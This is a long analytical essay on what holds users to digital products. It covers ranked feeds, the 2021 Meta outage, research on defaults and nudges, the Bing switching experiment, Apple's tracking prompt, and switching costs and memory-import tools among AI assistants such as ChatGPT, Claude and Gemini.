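In an earlier, larger test on Meta's platforms, Andrew Guess and colleagues studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, with their consent, from October to December 2020 (Princeton SPIA, 2023). Some got their posts newest first, and the rest kept the platforms' usual ranking. UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* reports that the chronological feed "substantially decreased" the time people spent on both platforms and how much they engaged with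 posts.

In Guess and colleagues' experiment, participants with the ranked feed spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average American user. Those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, or about a fifth less time than the ranked group. On Instagram the drop was about a tenth, and users with the chronological feed also spent more time on TikTok and YouTube. If the same happened across the whole platform, a company that dropped ranking on its own would lose part of its audience to rivals that kept it.

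The experiment detected no effect on political attitudes or polarization. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, presented this as good news for the company, writing in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that there was little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone caused harmful polarization.

The X result suggests that the Meta study may have found no political effect because nearly all its participants had already used ranked feeds for years. The study could test only what happens when ranking stops, not what happened when it began. If the effect persists through the accounts people follow, a null result is expected. A null result is also expected if ranking never had a political effect on Facebook, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

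An experiment on individuals also leaves the rest of the platform unchanged. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* notes that such an experiment cannot capture how ranking changes what people choose to post. Participants with a chronological feed in 2020 still saw posts written by people who wanted them to do well in a ranked feed. Meta had also made emergency changes to its ranking around the 2020 election, so the ranked feed used for comparison may have been tamer than usual.

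### The day Meta's services went down

On October 4, 2021, a faulty command during maintenance took Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp offline worldwide for about six hours. The outage shows how attached people were to the platforms as a whole, and that attachment affects how much a company risks by keeping a feed its users dislike. *User Behavior in Digital Markets* (Valet, 2026), a dissertation whose first chapter Valet wrote with Dominik Rehse, uses records from software that 11,864 people in the US and 2,420 in Spain had agreed to have on their devices.

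Valet calculates how much extra time users spent on other services for each minute lost on Meta's. The amount depended heavily on whether users multi-homed, meaning they had used the other kind of service at least once in the previous four weeks.

| Where the time went | Country | Already used such services | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other social media | US | 47 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Other social media | Spain | 81 seconds | Under 1 second |
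| Other messaging | US | 57 seconds | Under 1 second |
| Other messaging | Spain | 130 seconds | 20 seconds |

During the outage of Meta's services, people who had never used an alternative rarely switched to one, even though their friends had lost the same services at the same time. The exception was messaging in Spain, where Telegram was already popular. Many people put their devices down instead. In the US, total device use fell by an average of 19 minutes, more than the time lost on Meta's services alone, perhaps partly because fewer notifications drew people to their phones.

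The outage lasted only six hours, and most people must have expected Facebook to return, so they had little reason to set up an account elsewhere. American users shifted to other services mainly in the second half of the outage. A permanent shutdown would surely have pushed more of them to try something new. The figures are evidence that a second account makes leaving easier, but weaker evidence that people without one could never leave.

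Some of the change lasted. Valet divided users into thirds by the share of device time they had spent on Meta before the outage. Over the next four weeks, Meta's share among the heaviest third fell by 2.6 percentage points in the US and 2.9 in Spain, relative to the lightest third. The gap grew from about 1.4 points in the first week to more than 3.9 in the fourth. Among social media services in the US, TikTok and Snapchat gained the most.

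This is weaker evidence than the figures for the day itself. Heavy users might have returned toward their normal use after an unusually busy month, though the result held when Valet classified people by their use in an earlier period. The day after the outage, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who had leaked internal documents, testified against the company in the US Senate. Her testimony is unlikely to be the main cause, because heavy news readers did not cut back more than others. Still, a gap that keeps widening for a month after a six-hour outage looks partly like a trend already under way. Valet cannot rule that out because there is no comparison group of users unaffected by the outage.

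### Which parts were locked in, and by what

Cooper and Arnao argue that, because of network effects, a platform with enough members can attract people who would prefer a rival's design, so it has little need to please them. They blame today's feeds on weak competition. The outage fits the first part of that argument, since most people who were not already established on another platform did not become so.

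TikTok is a problem for the second part. It entered a market that Cooper and Arnao call closed, and it didn't need a user's friends to join. It then chose to maximize engagement, as the incumbents had. Cooper and Arnao reply that an ad-funded entrant has the same incentives as its rivals. That seems right, but it makes advertising, rather than network effects, the main explanation for ranking. More competition among companies that all sell attention might do little except make their ranking better at maximizing engagement.

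Ranking is therefore locked in mainly at the level of the company and the industry. If a company gave it up, users would spend less time on its platform and some of that time would go to competitors, so the company would lose advertising. It would also have to rewrite its employees' targets and tests. Users can sometimes leave the ranked feed just by choosing another tab, as they could on X in 2023. Leaving is harder on some platforms, such as Instagram, because the company designed it that way.

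| Convention | Where it is most locked in | What holds it there |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked feed | Company and industry | Advertising revenue, staff targets, loss of users' time to rivals |
| Like button | Company | Ranking depends on the data; visible counts are easier to give up |
| Infinite scroll | Industry, within social media | Short tests that reward longer sessions |
| Autoplay | Industry | Watch time, including at companies without ads |
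| Push notifications | Weakly, since Android 13 | Return visits, subject to the phone maker's rules |
| Accounts a person follows | User | Past choices that remain after a setting changes |

Advertising does not explain every case in the table. Netflix introduced autoplay a decade before it sold any ads, presumably because subscribers who watch more are less likely to cancel. Google removed infinite scroll from its search results, although it earns most of its money from ads. What a company measures seems to matter at least as much as how it makes money. Etsy, for example, measured purchases, and infinite scroll did worse on that measure.

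Habit is the hardest cause to isolate. Users' anger at redesigns shows that they dislike having a routine disturbed, and they objected to News Feed itself in 2006 for much the same reason. Yet they got used to it within months. If the outage did cause the growing gap among heavy Facebook and Instagram users, six hours were enough to loosen a habit of many years. Habit may have protected whichever feed people already had without giving them any lasting attachment to its design.

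## How strongly do defaults and familiar interfaces hold people?

People can keep a setting for years without being attached to it. Research on defaults offers four main reasons for this, and each needs a different remedy.

The most obvious reason people keep defaults is effort, since changing a setting takes time and requires knowing where to look. People who mean to change a setting can put it off every day, because the bother comes now and the benefit arrives in small amounts over months. People also read a default as advice, assuming that whoever chose it knew what suits most users. The last reason is loss aversion, which means that people feel a loss more keenly than a gain of the same size. They measure both from what they have now, so someone whose assistant already remembers her will see switching memory off as giving something up.

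Reducing the steps needed to change a setting helps people who keep the default because switching takes effort, and requiring people to choose helps those who put off the decision. Neither does much for people who keep the default because they take it for a recommendation.

### The average effect and its spread

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, pooled 58 comparisons covering 73,675 people. In each, one group had to opt in to something and the other had it unless they opted out. Preselecting an option raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). For yes-or-no choices, the average gain was about 27 percentage points, enough to raise uptake from 40% to 67%.

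The results varied a great deal. Of the 58 comparisons, 46 showed a clear positive effect and ten showed no significant effect. In the other two, people were less likely to take the option when it was the default. About 98% of the variation came from real differences between studies rather than chance in sampling.

Defaults worked better for consumer purchases than in other areas, and they seemed to work less well for environmental choices. Two trained raters also judged how much each study's default came across as advice, saved people effort, or felt like something they already had. Defaults that looked like advice or the status quo had larger effects, while saving effort made no detectable difference. The result for effort is weak because few of the experiments made opting out hard, as governments sometimes do. Chile first let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they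 renewed their identity cards, and later required a notarized statement.

The later re-estimates cover nudges, the broader group of design changes that steer people without forbidding anything. In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 effects of nudges and found an average effect of 0.43. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalyzed the same data, correcting for unsuccessful studies that were never published, and the average fell to 0.04. *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar correction to studies of environmental behavior. The overall average fell to zero, and the average for the 11 estimates that involved nudges fell from 0.35 to 0.17, with a range of uncertainty that reached zero.

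These corrections are also disputed. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that the model used by Maier and colleagues assumes that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. Under that assumption, an average near zero implies that nudges backfire about as often as they work, although 91% of the measured effects were positive. The data fit two explanations, either that researchers left many backfires unpublished or that most nudges have small positive effects and a few have large ones. Replication Index analyzed only the positive results, adjusted for selective publication, and got an average of 0.37. The research-methods blog Data Colada argues that any average of such different interventions is meaningless.

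For defaults alone, a bias check by Jachimowicz and colleagues suggested that the missing studies had larger effects, which would raise the average from 0.68 to 0.80. They advised caution about their bias checks because the results varied so much. The true average may well be below 0.68, but even an exact average would be a poor guide to the effect in any one setting.

The strength of a default depends partly on how long people take to decide. In four experiments reported in *The Limits of Defaults*, White and colleagues (2021) found that a default had a clear advantage when people decided quickly and little or none when they took longer. This is a concern for settings that new users meet while tapping through an app's opening screens, where they are likely to decide quickly.

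### Retirement savings over the long run

The best-known study of defaults is Madrian and Shea's *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), about a large American company's 401(k) plan, a retirement account that employees pay into from their wages. In 1998 the company began enrolling new employees automatically, putting 3% of their pay into a low-risk money market fund unless they opted out. About 86% of them took part, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before the change.

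Many also kept the preset 3% and the preset fund, a combination that few earlier employees had picked. Madrian and Shea attributed this partly to inertia and partly to employees taking the default as investment advice. Employees hired before the change who signed up only after it were also more likely than earlier joiners to choose the company's preset fund. Inertia cannot explain their choice, because they had no default to stay in.

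The effect on savings is much smaller over a working life. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) followed nine such plans. Employees often changed jobs, many withdrew their savings when they left, and many opted out of the automatic yearly increases that some plans add. After accounting for this behavior, Choi and colleagues calculated that automatic enrollment raised long-run saving by only 0.6% of income. The Boston College Center for Retirement Research's *Savings Boost from Auto-Enrollment Wanes Over Time* reports on firms that introduced automatic enrollment and automatic increases together. The gap in saving between employees hired before and after the change fell from 3.5% of income to 0.8% once the researchers accounted for employees' actual behavior.

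Employees who change jobs have to decide again about their pension plan, which interrupts the default. Users of an AI assistant face few such interruptions because their account and settings carry over from one phone to the next, so a default there could last longer than one in a pension plan.

### Paying people to try Bing

Comparisons of opt-in with opt-out leave out people who choose with no option preselected. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) includes such a group in a field experiment on Google and Bing, Microsoft's search engine.

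They recruited American desktop users through the survey panel Prolific in spring 2024 and had them install a browser extension that recorded their searches. The final sample was 1,461 people, 96% of whom mainly used Google. The researchers randomly assigned the Google users to four groups:

| Group | What happened | Bing's share of searches while people were paid | Bing's share near the end, about two months in |
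|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Saw instructions about bookmarks | No payment | About 1% |
| Active choice | Said which search engine they wanted as their default, then set it with guidance | No payment | 2.5% |
| Default change | Received $10 to use Bing for two days, with no reminder afterward | 73% | 40% |
| Switch bonus | Received $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then made an active choice | 60% | 22% |

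In the active-choice group, only 1.2% of Google users switched to Bing, while 14% of Bing users switched to Google. Bing is the default in Microsoft's Edge browser, so that default was apparently keeping more people from the search engine they preferred than Google's was.

Trying Bing made a much bigger difference. Of the Google users offered $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 58% switched, and a third of those stayed with Bing when they chose again without payment. In an exit survey, 66% of those who stayed said Bing was better than they had expected. The researchers had secretly reversed the order of Bing's results for some participants. Judging by the ratings, Google users had expected Bing's normal results to be almost as bad as the reversed ones.

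People in the default-change group were not asked to choose again. Among those who took the $10, Bing's share was still 66% after a week and 46% after two months. Some of these people had come to like Bing, and others had never got around to switching back. Allcott and colleagues separated these two effects by comparing this group with the bonus group, whose members all made a deliberate choice at the end.

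Bing had 73% of the default-change group's searches during the payment. The bonus group's results suggest that about 22% would choose Bing once they knew it, so roughly 51 percentage points came from users who would have preferred Google. Bing's share settled at 40%, which is 18 points above 22%, so about 35% of those searches never went back to Google. The full model estimates that 34% of users are permanently inattentive, with a confidence interval from 20% to 41%. It also estimates that switching costs less than one cent, based mainly on the tiny gap between the active-choice and control groups.

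The exit survey results are roughly consistent with this. Of those in the default-change group who still used Bing, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort, and 38% said they wanted to keep it.

The 34% figure assumes that both groups learned the same amount about Bing, though one had two paid days with it and the other had two weeks. If the two-day group learned less, fewer of its members truly preferred Bing and the inattentive share was higher. "Permanently" here means two months. The participants were younger and better educated than the average American adult, and they were willing to install tracking software for money. The experiment did not include phones, where switching may be harder.

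In Allcott and colleagues' model, removing inattention, switching costs and mistaken beliefs would raise Bing's share from 11% to 24%, so most people would still use Google. Making Bing the default in every browser would add 39 points to its share, but it would cost consumers an average of $73 a year each, because many would be stuck with a search engine they like less. A default can therefore shift market share a lot without reflecting what people prefer. It also keeps people from trying the alternative, and in this experiment that mattered more than the trouble of switching.

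### Apple's tracking permission

Asking people to choose had a far larger effect when Apple did it in April 2021. Until then, apps could read an iPhone's advertising identifier, a code that lets advertisers recognize the same person in different apps, unless the user turned this off in settings. Industry estimates suggest that between a fifth and a third of Americans had done so. With iOS 14.5, Apple made every app ask before tracking people, with the buttons "Ask App Not to Track" and "Allow".

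Estimates differ widely on how many people agreed to tracking after Apple required apps to ask permission. In the first weeks, the analytics company Flurry estimated about 4% in the United States and 12% worldwide, and its worldwide estimate reached about 25% a year later. AppsFlyer, which measures advertising, reported around 40%, but it counted only people who had seen a prompt, in apps whose makers had chosen to show one. Even by AppsFlyer's estimate, most people refused tracking, which most had previously left on.

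The two cases differ in what people already wanted. Google users who had to choose mostly chose Google, so the default matched their preference. Most iPhone users did not want apps to track them, but the old default lasted because few of them knew about the switch or bothered to use it.

Apple replaced a preset with a compulsory question and wrote the question itself, so it did more than switch the default from on to off. The word "track" is unflattering, and more people might have agreed to a prompt that asked about "relevant ads." In 2025 France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million over the way it had introduced the prompt, which the authority considered unduly burdensome for other companies' apps.

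Apple's change was expensive for companies that relied on the old setting. Meta estimated that it would lose about $10 billion in revenue in 2022. Meta probably would not have given up that much money voluntarily, but Apple controlled the phone and could make the decision. An AI company that sets its own memory default has no outside company that can overrule it in this way, unless its assistant runs inside another company's operating system.

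### Practice and loyalty to websites

Skill can also hold people to an interface. People get faster at a task with practice, but the gains shrink over time. The usual formula is T = B × N^(−a), where T is the time the task takes on the Nth attempt, B is the time the first attempt took, and a is the speed of learning. If a is 0.2, each doubling of practice cuts the time by about 13%. A visit to an online shop that took ten minutes at first would take 8.7 minutes the second time and 6.6 the eighth.

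*Cognitive Lock-In and the Power Law of Practice* (2003), by Eric Johnson, Steven Bellman and Gerald Lohse, examined whether familiar interfaces hold online shoppers. They used records of American households' visits to book, music and travel sites in the late 1990s. On most sites, people's visits got shorter as they returned. The sites that people learned fastest generally had the highest purchase rates. The researchers concluded that the time needed to learn another store's layout discourages shoppers from switching, and they called this effect cognitive lock-in.

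The link between learning and buying is a correlation. A site that is easy to learn may also have better prices or selection, and returning customers may be quicker because they already know what they want. Another 2003 study, by Randolph Bucklin and Catarina Sismeiro, found that repeat visitors to a website looked at fewer pages but did not spend less time on each, which fits the idea that people learn their way around a site.

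In *Explaining Cognitive Lock-In* (2007), Kyle Murray and Gerald Häubl describe experiments designed to isolate the effect of skill. Participants practiced tasks on one interface and later chose between it and a competitor. Practice made them prefer the interface they knew. This preference depended on whether they were choosing for the kind of task they had practiced, and errors made while learning weakened it. Murray and Häubl attribute the preference to a skill-based habit, a routine that runs automatically once a familiar goal triggers it.

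### When rival products look alike

A habit this specific should carry over to a rival that copies the layout. People trained on one product then already know how to use the other, and the layout becomes harder for anyone to abandon. This likely applies to chat assistants, since nearly all of them share the chat box. Neither the website study nor the laboratory experiments tested near-identical products, but there are some cases in the history of software.

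Lotus 1-2-3 was the leading spreadsheet of the 1980s, and its users opened the menus with the slash key and knew many command sequences by heart. Borland copied the menu structure into its own spreadsheet, Quattro Pro, so that Lotus users could switch without relearning the commands. Lotus sued and lost on appeal in 1995. Microsoft's Excel also accepted the slash key, and it took over the market, partly because Lotus was slow to move to Windows. Excel still opens its menus when a user presses slash, even though Lotus 1-2-3 has been discontinued.

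The search experiment is a more direct test of the claim that similar interfaces make switching easier. Google and Bing both present a box and a list of links, and the estimated switching cost was close to zero. After two weeks, 57% of the former Google users who chose to stay with Bing said they had gotten used to it. Yet almost nobody had switched before the researchers offered money. Similar design removes the need to relearn, but it does not give people a reason to try an alternative. Assistant users are better placed to switch because many already use several assistants.

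Evidence that a shared layout keeps the whole industry from changing it is mixed. In 2007, Microsoft replaced the familiar menus in Office with the ribbon, a wide band of icons. Users complained, but Microsoft kept the ribbon and they learned it. Users also complained when Microsoft removed the Start button from Windows 8 in 2012, and the company restored it a year later. An AI company that dropped the chat box would be in a weaker position than Microsoft was, because its users could find the old layout at any competitor the same day. So far, companies have mostly added voice and background agents alongside the box.

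The argument applies less well to an assistant's interaction defaults. Users need no skill to be remembered or to receive a morning briefing, so a company could withdraw either feature without making anyone relearn anything. But if every assistant has memory, people may come to see it as part of what an assistant is, much as the employees Madrian and Shea studied took a preset fund as advice. An experiment like the one on Bing could measure how strong that expectation is by turning memory off for some users for two weeks, then letting them choose whether to turn it back on.

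## What does it cost to leave an AI assistant?

A switching cost is the money, time, data or habits a user loses by moving to another product. In the search experiment by Allcott and colleagues, moving from Google to Bing cost people less than a cent, because a search engine holds little that a user would have to rebuild. An assistant with memory holds more, so someone who leaves one after a year may have to explain their job, allergies and preferred style of reply again.

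### Bargains for new customers

Paul Klemperer worked out how companies compete when customers find it costly to leave. His 2007 survey with Joseph Farrell, *Coordination and Lock-In*, covers the simple case of a service that people buy twice. Suppose two companies sell the same service, which costs each of them $10 a month to provide, and switching takes $4 worth of a customer's time. In the second month, her company can charge her $14, because switching to a rival that charges $10 would also cost her $14 in total. Expecting this $4 profit, both companies compete for new customers by cutting the first month's price to $6, which uses up the later profit.

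A customer pays $6 and then $14, for a total of $20, the same as if moving had cost her nothing. Farrell and Klemperer thought that real markets usually turn out worse for customers than this. A company that must charge everyone one price may keep it high for its existing customers and let a smaller rival take the new ones. Companies also have less reason to pursue each other's customers, because they would have to compensate those customers for the trouble of moving.

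Jean-Pierre Dubé, Günter Hitsch and Peter Rossi reached a different result in *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?* (2009). In records of American households' orange juice and margarine purchases, they found that people tended to stay with the brand they had bought last. They then simulated how companies would set prices for such shoppers, and found prices as much as 18% lower than without switching costs. Loosely attached customers will leave if the price rises much, so a company gains little by charging them more. It gains more by cutting the price to win new customers, some of whom will stay.

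Whether switching costs hurt users therefore depends on how strongly they deter people from leaving and how many new customers are still to come. Assistants have gained a great many new customers. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, by Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues, analyzes worldwide data on seven assistants' mobile apps from May 2023 to December 2025, when ChatGPT's daily users rose from 122 million to 392 million. By Klemperer's logic, companies offer bargains during such growth, and terms should get worse once most people who want an assistant have one. Cohen and colleagues also expect more pressure on users as growth slows, but mainly because OpenAI and Anthropic have been losing money and investors may lose patience.

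### What users pay when the product is free

Cohen and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of ChatGPT's users never pay. A company can still make the service worse for them by showing ads, training models on their conversations, letting staff read those conversations or tightening usage limits.

Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, put dollar values on three of these. Zou, who works for the AI analytics company Profound, surveyed 1,999 American assistant users in June 2026. Each respondent made six choices between two imaginary plans, with the option of taking neither. The plans differed in monthly price, in whether people reviewed the conversations, in whether the company trained models on them and in whether answers contained sponsored content. Dividing the effect of each feature by the effect of one dollar gives the monthly price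 that would offset it:

| Feature to avoid | Worth to the average user, per month |
|---|---|
| People reviewing conversations | $11.20 |
| Sponsored content in answers | $6.46 |
| Training on conversations | $2.97 |

People choosing between imaginary plans do not spend real money, so the ranking is more reliable than the amounts.

OpenAI has already raised the cost in one of these ways by adding ads to ChatGPT. It began testing them in the United States in February 2026, more than three years after it launched ChatGPT as a free product. The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Ads Arrive in Europe, Starting With the Free Tier* (2026) describes how they expanded to 31 European countries in August. Users can turn off ad personalization, but they have to pay for a higher plan to remove the ads. Klemperer's model predicts a generous start followed by a charge, but a company with a billion users and large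 bills would probably do the same even if its users could easily leave. Unlimited text chats also arrived in August, so the product got better in one respect while the ads made it worse in another.

Users cannot respond to a drawback they do not know about. About 60% of Zou's respondents did not know whether their assistant trained on their conversations, although more than 80% were concerned about how companies used that data. Ads are visible, so a company is more likely to lose users by adding ads than by changing its training policy.

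### A worked example

Suppose a user would get $3 a month more value from a rival assistant, through better answers or fewer ads. Over 12 months, that is $36. Giving the rival the information her current assistant already has would take four hours. She values her time at $15 an hour, so switching would cost her $60, and she stays. If an import tool cut the work to half an hour, switching would cost $7.50, and she would leave.

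| | Re-teaching by hand | Using an import tool |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | 4 hours | Half an hour |
| Switching cost | $60 | $7.50 |
| Gain over 12 months | $36 | $36 |
| Net result of moving | −$24 | +$28.50 |
| Months until the move pays off | 20 | 2.5 |

Without the import tool, her current company could make its product worth almost $2 a month less to her and still keep her, but not much less than that. Zou's average user would pay $6.46 a month, or about $78 a year, to avoid sponsored answers. That user would have reason to switch to an equally good free assistant without ads, even if switching cost $60.

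The four-hour figure is an assumption and may be too high. Someone who uses a second assistant alongside the first can teach it gradually as she works, without setting aside an afternoon. The example also assumes that she knows the rival is better for her. Google users in the search experiment underrated Bing until somebody paid them to try it, and an import tool doesn't help a person who doesn't want to switch.

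### How many people use several assistants

Zou recruited respondents through Prolific and weighted them to match the age and education of American assistant users. The survey asked which assistants people had used in the past month and which one they used for most of their tasks. The last column divides the second figure by the first.

| Assistant | Used in past month | Main assistant | Share of its users who make it their main one |
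|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 86% | 58% | 68% |
| Gemini | 77% | 25% | 33% |
| Claude | 34% | 7% | 21% |
| Copilot | 35% | 4% | 12% |

ChatGPT and Gemini reach almost as many people as each other, but ChatGPT is far more often the one that people settle on.

Four in five respondents had tried a second assistant, and about 43% relied on different assistants for different kinds of task. The second figure is the better measure of multi-homing, but it may be too low. Zou counted only people who named different main assistants for at least two of six kinds of task, which excluded anyone who used assistants for just one kind. Using two assistants for the same task did not count either, though it seems to be common. According to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits*, 70% of consumers in its surveys used ChatGPT for learning and self-improvement and 60% used Gemini, so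 at least 30% must have used both for that purpose.

People who split their tasks between assistants seem to do so partly based on quality. Claude was the main assistant for 7% of Zou's respondents overall but for 33% of those who used AI for coding, close to ChatGPT's 39%. Respondents who mainly used Claude were the most likely to rely on a second assistant, at 51%, and those who mainly used Gemini were the least likely, at 38%.

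*Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026), a smaller survey from late 2025, found similar rates of people trying different assistants. Of 170 people who gave complete answers, 82% had used two or more assistants in the past six months and 53% had used three or more. Respondents were recruited mainly through technology forums on Reddit and professional networks. Nearly 80% used AI daily and many were programmers or students, so they were enthusiasts rather than typical users.

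Awan and colleagues conclude that switching costs are negligible, since anyone can open a rival in another browser tab, but their figures support only the narrower claim that adding an assistant is easy. Giving one up may still be hard if, for example, a person uses three assistants but keeps her whole history in one. Among the 45 Claude users who rated it, those who used more assistants were less satisfied with Claude, and Awan and colleagues suggest they may still be looking for something better.

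They also asked paying users what they would do if the price went up by 25%. Of 69 people who paid for ChatGPT, 43% said they would keep their plan, 22% would move to a cheaper one, 20% would switch to a competitor and 14% would stop using AI tools. If they all did so, the people who kept their plan would bring OpenAI only 54% of what the whole group had paid before, leaving it very little pricing power. But people probably overstate how readily they would leave, since a survey answer doesn't commit them to anything.

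### Market shares and churn

Assistants' market shares changed quickly in 2026. The main estimates come from Sensor Tower and Apptopia, two companies that measure app use. EMARKETER's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share* mentions events in February and March, which suggests that its later figures date from about March 2026.

| What the share measures | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Source |
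|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily users of mobile apps, worldwide, December 2025 | 78.5% | 12.5% | 0.5% | Cohen and colleagues, from Sensor Tower |
| Daily users in the US, about September 2025 | 57% | 13% | 1.5% | EMARKETER, from Apptopia |
| Daily users in the US, about March 2026 | 42% | 25% | 4% | EMARKETER, from Apptopia |
| Monthly users, worldwide, end of May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% | PYMNTS, from Sensor Tower |

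The sources' measures differ too much to compare their figures, but ChatGPT's share was falling in each. Cohen and colleagues put it at 89% at the start of their study.

An assistant's market share can fall without anyone leaving it. In June 2026, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reported that ChatGPT's share had dropped while more than a billion people were using it every month. Sensor Tower appears to divide each assistant's monthly users by the sum for all assistants, so a person who uses three assistants counts three times in the total. The shares are in the same proportions as the monthly counts, which 凤凰网's *数据机构：ChatGPT全球市场份额首次跌破50%* (2026) gives as over 1.1 billion for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude. If ten people use only ChatGPT and five of them start using Gemini as well, ChatGPT's share drops from 100% to 67% although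 nobody has left.

Churn, the rate at which users stop using an app, is a more relevant measure here. EMARKETER reports a churn rate of 25% for ChatGPT, the lowest of any assistant, and 36% for Claude and Grok, but does not give the period over which Apptopia measured it. Claude's rate had fallen by 20 percentage points. Apptopia's Tom Grant took this as a sign that users were finding lasting value in Claude, but churn would also fall if users had stored more in the app and felt less able to leave.

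Frequent use is just as ambiguous. In December 2025, 43.5% of ChatGPT's monthly users opened the app on a given day, compared with 19.5% for Claude and 17% for Gemini. Cohen and colleagues interpret ChatGPT's figure as a habit forming on a large scale. They also expect saved memories, searchable histories and custom instructions to make switching harder over time. This is a forecast, because the app data cover only how often people came back and how much they spent.

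Some of Gemini's growth comes from Google's placement of it on Android. PYMNTS reports that 73% of people who use dedicated AI apps on Android phones used Gemini, compared with 49% on iPhones, and attributes the gap to that placement. Placement probably explains much of the gap, though Android buyers may also like Google's products more or be less willing to pay for ChatGPT.

### Satisfied or stuck?

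Someone who uses ChatGPT every day for two months may think it is the best assistant or may be unwilling to start over with another. Surveys taken at one point in time cannot easily separate these reasons. Zou asked people to rate their reasons for using their main assistant on a five-point scale. Claude's main users gave the highest scores for how well it matched their needs (4.0) and the lowest for habit (3.3), while Gemini's reported the lowest switching cost (2.9). This suggests that Claude's users in particular chose it deliberately, but people are not always good judges of their own habits. Zou says the survey cannot settle how much task fit matters compared with habit.

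Evidence on trust is consistent with either lock-in or a preference for ChatGPT. Among 592 people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT, 59% trusted Claude more, yet ChatGPT had eight times as many main users. Lock-in could explain this, but people who know Claude well enough to rank it have often chosen to try it, and a person can trust Claude more and still prefer ChatGPT for its images or voice. Of Claude's users, 76% put it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of people who had heard of it but not used it. If trying Claude raised their trust, many people who have stayed with ChatGPT may be underrating Claude. It is equally possible that people who already trusted Claude were the ones who tried it.

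Awan and colleagues found that the 100 respondents who had started with ChatGPT rated it 4.16 out of 5 on average, while the 39 who had used another assistant first rated it 2.82. The researchers suggest that people judge later products by the one they learned on, which would be a form of user-level lock-in that no import tool could remove. But people who started with ChatGPT and disliked it may have stopped using it before the survey, leaving only satisfied users in that group. Those who began elsewhere may also have wanted something different from the start.

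Three kinds of data would help decide the matter:

- An experiment could pay randomly chosen ChatGPT users to use a rival for two weeks and then let them choose freely. Half of them would import their memories first. If many more of the importers stayed with the rival, stored context had been holding them. If few in either group stayed, ChatGPT suited them better. If most people in both groups stayed, they had simply not known how good the rival was.
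- Records of people's use over time would show whether long-standing users are less likely to leave than newer ones when a rival improves. Awan and colleagues propose following people for six to twelve months, which would also show who drops out.
- OpenAI introduced ads at different times in different countries. If ChatGPT's use hardly fell where ads arrived, compared with similar countries that did not yet have them, then people either mind ads less than they told Zou or find it hard to leave.

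Existing figures allow a rough comparison between old and new users. ChatGPT had 89% of daily app users at the start of Cohen and colleagues' study and, by their numbers, took about 75% of the net growth that followed. Because people new to assistants had no history to lose, this suggests that ChatGPT's lead depends more on its brand and quality than on stored memories, although net growth also includes people who added a second assistant.

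### Moving a memory from one assistant to another

Anthropic and Google both introduced tools in March 2026 that let people bring their memories from other assistants. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* gives the steps for moving to Claude:

1. The user copies a prompt that Anthropic has written and pastes it into her old assistant. It asks for every stored memory, with dates and in her own words where possible, and tells the assistant not to summarize.
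2. She opens Claude's settings and selects "Start import".
3. She pastes in the old assistant's answer. Claude extracts the main points and saves them as separate entries, which she can review.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, pointed out on March 1 that the feature for moving memories to Claude is simply a prompt. It therefore works without the old company's cooperation. Moving away from Claude works the same way, since a user can ask it to write out its memories word for word and paste them elsewhere. Shanklin (2026) found the process simple for people who know where to look, in *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information*.

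Users lose some information when they switch assistants. Anthropic labels memory imports experimental, and Claude may drop personal details because Anthropic designed its memory around work. A user who wants Claude to remember her sister's name may have to add it herself.

The tool Google announced in *Make the switch* (Sanglaji, 2026) also begins with a prompt to paste into the old assistant, and it can import whole conversations too. According to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, the user asks her old assistant's company for an export, which can take up to a day, and receives a link to a ZIP file by email. She then uploads the file, which can be up to 5 gigabytes. Her old chats appear in Gemini's menu with an icon marking them as imported, and she can search or continue them. Google may use imported chats to train its models, so a user who refused this with her old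 assistant can end up agreeing to it by switching.

| | Memory import to Claude | Memory import to Gemini | Chat import to Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user supplies | Text written by the old assistant | Text written by the old assistant | A ZIP file from the old company |
| What moves | Mainly work-related facts and preferences | Facts, preferences and relationships | The text of past chats |
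| What does not | Some personal details | The conversations themselves | Images, generated files and project files |
| Who cannot use it | People using only the mobile app | Under-18s, work and school accounts, and users in the European Economic Area (EEA), Switzerland and the UK | The same groups |

Google's *Transfer your history to Gemini* lists the files that do not transfer. These files may matter more than the memories to someone who has built up a project over several months.

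A memory import copies the old assistant's inferences about a user. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) describes the example in Google's launch demo, a "User Onboarding Memory Log" that the old assistant had compiled from remarks in months of chats. Gaertner objects that such a log contains "what a system decided you meant" more than what the user said. The import also copies mistakes. Grush's chatbot had stored his imaginary investments as real, and an import could have passed that error to the new assistant. Starting over takes longer but leaves the errors behind.

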